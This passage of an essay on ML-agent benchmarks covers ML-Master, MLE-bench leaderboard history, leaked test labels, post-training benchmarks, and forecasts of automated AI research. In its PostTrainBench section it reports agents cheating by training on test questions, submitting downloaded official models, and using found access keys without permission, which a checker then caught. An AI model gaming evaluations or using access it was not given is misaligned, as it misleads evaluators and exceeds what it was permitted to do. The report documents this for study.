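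Noise can also mislead the search before the final choice. Picking the right solution at the end recovered everything that a search guided by test scores would have gained for the MCTS agent, but only a little over 60% of it for the greedy agents, because they had already spent time building on the wrong solutions. This is a point in favour of ML-Master's approach, since a search that spreads its attempts depends less on any one score.

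If a bug or a lucky data split produces an unrealistically good record score, no legitimate solution can earn ML-Master's quality reward for the rest of the run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues observed such bugs in their own agent, including one that produced perfect validation scores.

AIRA2 addresses this by taking scoring away from the agent. The labelled data is split once, before the search starts, into 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agent never sees the labels in either 10% set. A separate program scores every solution in the same way and reports only the result.

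On a selection of 30 MLE-bench contests, this raised AIRA2's medal rate at 24 hours from 46.5% to 57.8%, even though the agent had less data to train on. It mattered more in longer runs, where the average percentile rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72 hours with the fixed scoring but stayed at about 56 without it. Choosing the final solution with the search set worked nearly as well as using the untouched set, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy, inconsistent scoring rather than overfitting to the validation data. ML-Master could adopt the same procedure without changing its search or memory.

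### ML-Master's place on the leaderboard

The ML-Master group's claim to first place was reasonable when they made it, since the best full-benchmark score in any other published paper in mid-June 2025 was R&D-Agent's 22.4%. The dates on Chan and colleagues' leaderboard suggest that ML-Master was never first, because its entry is dated 17 June and AIRA-dojo's 31.6%, with OpenAI's o3, is dated 15 May. But the leaderboard doesn't show when each entry became public, and Toledo and colleagues didn't post their AIRA-dojo paper until 3 July, two weeks after the ML-Master paper. ML-Master's lead can't have lasted much more than a month.

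| Entry date | Agent | Base model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| 17 June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| 28 July 2025 | Neo | undisclosed | 36 | 34.2% |
| 12 September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| 10 November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
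| 16 December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| 27 December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| 5 January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |

ML-Master 2.0 led for 11 days, going by the entry dates. Scores have continued to rise since. In August 2026, *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* reported 64.9% in 12 hours for Iris, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier agent, AIBuildAI, had reached 63.1% in 24 hours with the same model.

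*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from Google and Johns Hopkins University scored 70.7% on the full benchmark in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. These were the best figures as of November 2026, with the 24-hour score equal to the previous best. The agent keeps a list of problems that may be limiting its score, with possible solutions and its confidence in each, and tests one change at a time. As with AIRA2, a separate program does the validation scoring, using labels hidden from the agent.

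### Leaked answers and unequal conditions

One leaderboard entry is higher still. Disarray, an agent that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has 77.8% in 24 hours, but its entry carries a mark for test-set leakage. In some contests, the files that MLE-bench gives the agent contain the answers:

- In a contest to find structures in kidney images, the test folder includes their outlines.
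- In a contest to locate smartphones, it includes the log of the reference receiver that supplied the true positions.
- In a gesture-recognition contest, the test files still have their labels.

The pizza-request contest, with its revealing data field, is the fourth known case. Chan and colleagues have postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark because changing the contests now would invalidate existing scores. For submissions since late April 2025, they mark an entry when its developers say the agent used leaked labels. Neither ML-Master entry is marked, but an entry that used leaked labels could also be unmarked if its developers didn't notice or report the leak.

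Four contests are worth at most 5.3 percentage points. Disarray is about 12 contests ahead of the best unmarked entry, so these known leaks can't explain most of its lead. Other faults affect the scores too. One chemistry contest lacks the structures of the test molecules, which makes it harder than the original. In three of the Lite contests, the top and median human scores are so close that tiny differences can decide a medal.

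Even without leaks, the leaderboard isn't a controlled comparison. It lists each agent's base model and running time but not its hardware, and any of the three can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring entries. PiEvolve rose from 52.0% to 61.3%, a gain of seven contests, when its time limit was raised from 12 to 24 hours. AIDE with o1-preview rose from 35.2% to 45.9% on MLE-bench Lite when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment, on a faster GPU than the benchmark recommends. On the 30 contests used to test AIRA2, its medal rate was 41.1% with one GPU and 57.8% with eight. Famou-Agent 2.0 beat ML-Master 2.0 by about two contests but used a different base model, so the result is weak evidence that its design is better.

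## What the results say about forecasts of automated AI research

In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench's contests, and by November 2026 the best agents won them in more than 70%. If agents keep improving this fast at machine-learning engineering, they may soon be able to do AI research, and would then speed up the development of their successors. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that ML-Master's raising of the best MLE-bench score from 22.4% to 29.3% within a month is a sign of rapid progress towards AI-for-AI. The rise over two years is better evidence, because the 22.4% came from another group's agent with a different base model, so the month between the two papers doesn't measure a rate of progress.

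### The case for extrapolating

ML-Master repeatedly writes code, trains models and measures the results for 12 hours without help. Chan and colleagues chose the MLE-bench contests to reflect the everyday skills of machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies, so an agent that does well on them could probably take over some of that work.

ML-Master also came from a university group that used one GPU per attempt and DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. Forecasters who watch only a few leading companies could miss progress like this. However, the group depended on DeepSeek for the model, so the result shows that a small team can get much more out of an existing model, which is far cheaper than training a better one.

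A laboratory that tests a new model in a simple scaffold may also badly underestimate it, as the gap between Codex and the ML-Master workflow with GPT-5.4 suggests. In Chan and colleagues' first tests, the general-purpose scaffolds MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. The medal rate of o1-preview with AIDE doubled to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts at each contest instead of a single one, though this overstates what the agent could do alone, since it wouldn't know which attempt had won a medal.

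### What MLE-bench leaves out

AI researchers have to choose their own questions, data and metrics, and may not learn for months whether they chose well. Kaggle's organisers make these choices for ML-Master.

The contests also need little computing power. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE, it won medals in 9.1% of contests with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. Those early scores therefore mostly measured whether a model could write a sensible program. Later agents use their hardware more, but none has to decide whether an idea justifies a training run on thousands of GPUs.

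The problems are also familiar. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well when a well-known approach was enough, but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes. People have published solutions to many of these contests, and the base models have probably seen some of those solutions in training. Chan and colleagues disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to a popular public solution, which catches copying, but an agent can still benefit from knowing which approach won.

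MLE-bench scores therefore support the forecast only to the extent that AI research consists of improving a known metric by known methods. Tests on language models and on a company's working systems give a better idea of this.

### Post-training language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the post-training. An agent gets a small raw model, meaning one without post-training, and has 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to raise the model's score on a given test. The agent has internet access but no starter code or training data, so it must find or create the data and choose the training method. Four raw models and seven tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice, make 28 combinations. The overall score is an average that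 gives more weight to tests on which official post-training brings smaller gains.

| Post-training by | Agent's base model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (raw models) | – | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
| EvoMaster | GPT-5.4 | 13.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | Chen, Peng and colleagues |
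| the models' own developers | – | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

EvoMaster, the framework behind ML-Master 2.0, lost its large advantage over Codex here. Zhu and colleagues used the same base model for both, and EvoMaster scored two points lower, about the difference one would expect between repeated runs of one agent. EvoMaster also spent 77% less on the base model. Its workflow varies with the type of task, so this wasn't a direct test of ML-Master 2.0. But the result suggests that a scaffold's advantage on Kaggle contests is a poor predictor of how well the same framework will do on other machine-learning work. Both agents also scored below the 18.1% that the raw models reach without training when their prompts include a few worked examples.

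Some scaffolds seem to help with post-training. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.7% for a general research agent with two Gemini models, compared with 22.0% for the stronger of the two in OpenCode, a general coding agent. The research agent had 24 hours on an A100, while OpenCode had 10 hours on an H100, which may explain some of the gain. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several scaffolds built for post-training that also raised scores. One of them, DataMaster, keeps a tree of attempts at preparing the training data and a shared memory of what worked. ML-Master's general approach may therefore be useful for post-training once someone rebuilds it around the choice of data.

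Better base models have brought the largest gains. In March 2026 the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the raw models and the official versions, and Fable 5, running in an ordinary coding agent, later closed 79%. These results are stronger evidence for rapid automation than ML-Master's medals, because post-training is part of how AI companies build their products.

The comparison with the official models is imperfect because their developers wanted assistants that were good at many things, while the agents trained a separate model for each test. That is how an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max could bring Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, when Google's own version scored 67%. The developers had an advantage too, since they typically used thousands of GPU hours. The remaining gap also varies by test. Fable 5 came close to the official models on school mathematics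 (83.5% compared with 87.0%) but not on competition mathematics (13.3% compared with 29.2%).

Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting official models they had downloaded, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A language model checks each run for cheating, and flagged runs get only the raw model's score. A company that left its experiments to agents would need similar checks to trust the results.

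### Agents on Meta's search rankers

Meta has tried agents on a system that handles more than a billion search requests a day. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, November 2026) describes a month-long attempt to improve the model that ranks suggested searches when a user taps the search bar. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. In each round it looked for ideas, picked about seven changes and trained a version of the ranker with each. It also retrained the current ranker to see how much results varied by chance.

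The agent completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes. In a test on real users lasting more than a week, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%) but also made the results slower to appear. Several changes were new to the team, although the agent had drawn them from published research.

The 325 figure is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues kept any change that beat the retrained ranker by at least the average difference between earlier repeat runs. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 20% of changes with no effect would pass by luck, and 30% of the changes did pass. The test on users is much better evidence that the agent made real progress, but Li and colleagues did not compare that progress with what engineers could have done with the same month and computing power.

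The project used about 360,000 GPU hours, roughly what 30,000 ML-Master attempts at a Kaggle contest would use. An agent can therefore run the same kind of cycle on a far larger scale than the one MLE-bench tests. The study also gives some support to ML-Master's premise about long histories. When Li and colleagues gave an earlier version of the agent its full record of experiments, about a third of its code changes were malformed. With a structured summary and stricter rules for its output, the share fell to 0.8%.

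Engineers still made the decisions that Kaggle's organisers make for ML-Master. The earlier agent had optimised click prediction, and the engineers found that this metric rewarded searches that were easy to predict and didn't reliably help users. They replaced it with a formula that gives 30% weight to clicks and 70% to what users do afterwards. When the earlier agent failed eight times in a row at tuning the optimiser, they told it to work on the model's architecture instead. They also reviewed the final model and ran the test on users. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes a similar project for advertising models, in which engineers also review the agent's proposals.

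In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested their ability to make such choices (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check. This supports the main objection to extrapolating from MLE-bench, since the skill MLE-bench measures is improving faster than the judgement research also needs.

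### What forecasters rely on

ML-Master seems to have had no role in the best-known forecasts of automated AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was published two months before the ML-Master paper. They based it on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their earlier forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later built a model to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. It relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation. Medal rates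 have the same problem, since even an agent that won a medal in every contest might be unable to replace a researcher.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their methods include extrapolations of research skill and of Anthropic's automation figures, but none uses an MLE-bench score as a direct input.

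The biggest single source for Lifland and colleagues was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put progress five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measured progress at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

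The new forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which is a limitation of MLE-bench too. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

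Even an agent that did much of the engineering might speed up research less than one would expect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, quadrupling labour while computing power stays fixed only doubles the rate at which researchers improve their algorithms.

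### What the laboratories measure

Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models, and suggested similar uses in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. A medal rate can serve as an early warning in such a policy, but it can't show whether research has sped up. Anthropic now has a threshold for such a speedup. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

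Outside evaluators also use tasks closer to an AI laboratory's own work. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

Anthropic has also published a graph of how far it has automated its research and development tasks over time. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and get late 2027 for AI that can replace the best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a similar extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But the share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace,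 AI would also have to speed up the other three quarters.

A new MLE-bench score would not directly change any of these figures. Lifland and colleagues' forecast would change if METR revised its estimate for Anthropic, and Anthropic's automation figures describe the company's own work. MLE-bench could still affect forecasts of when agents will be able to run experiments towards a fixed metric without help. A very low score from a new model in a good scaffold would be a reason to forecast a later date. A higher score would add little because agents already win medals in more than 70% of contests.
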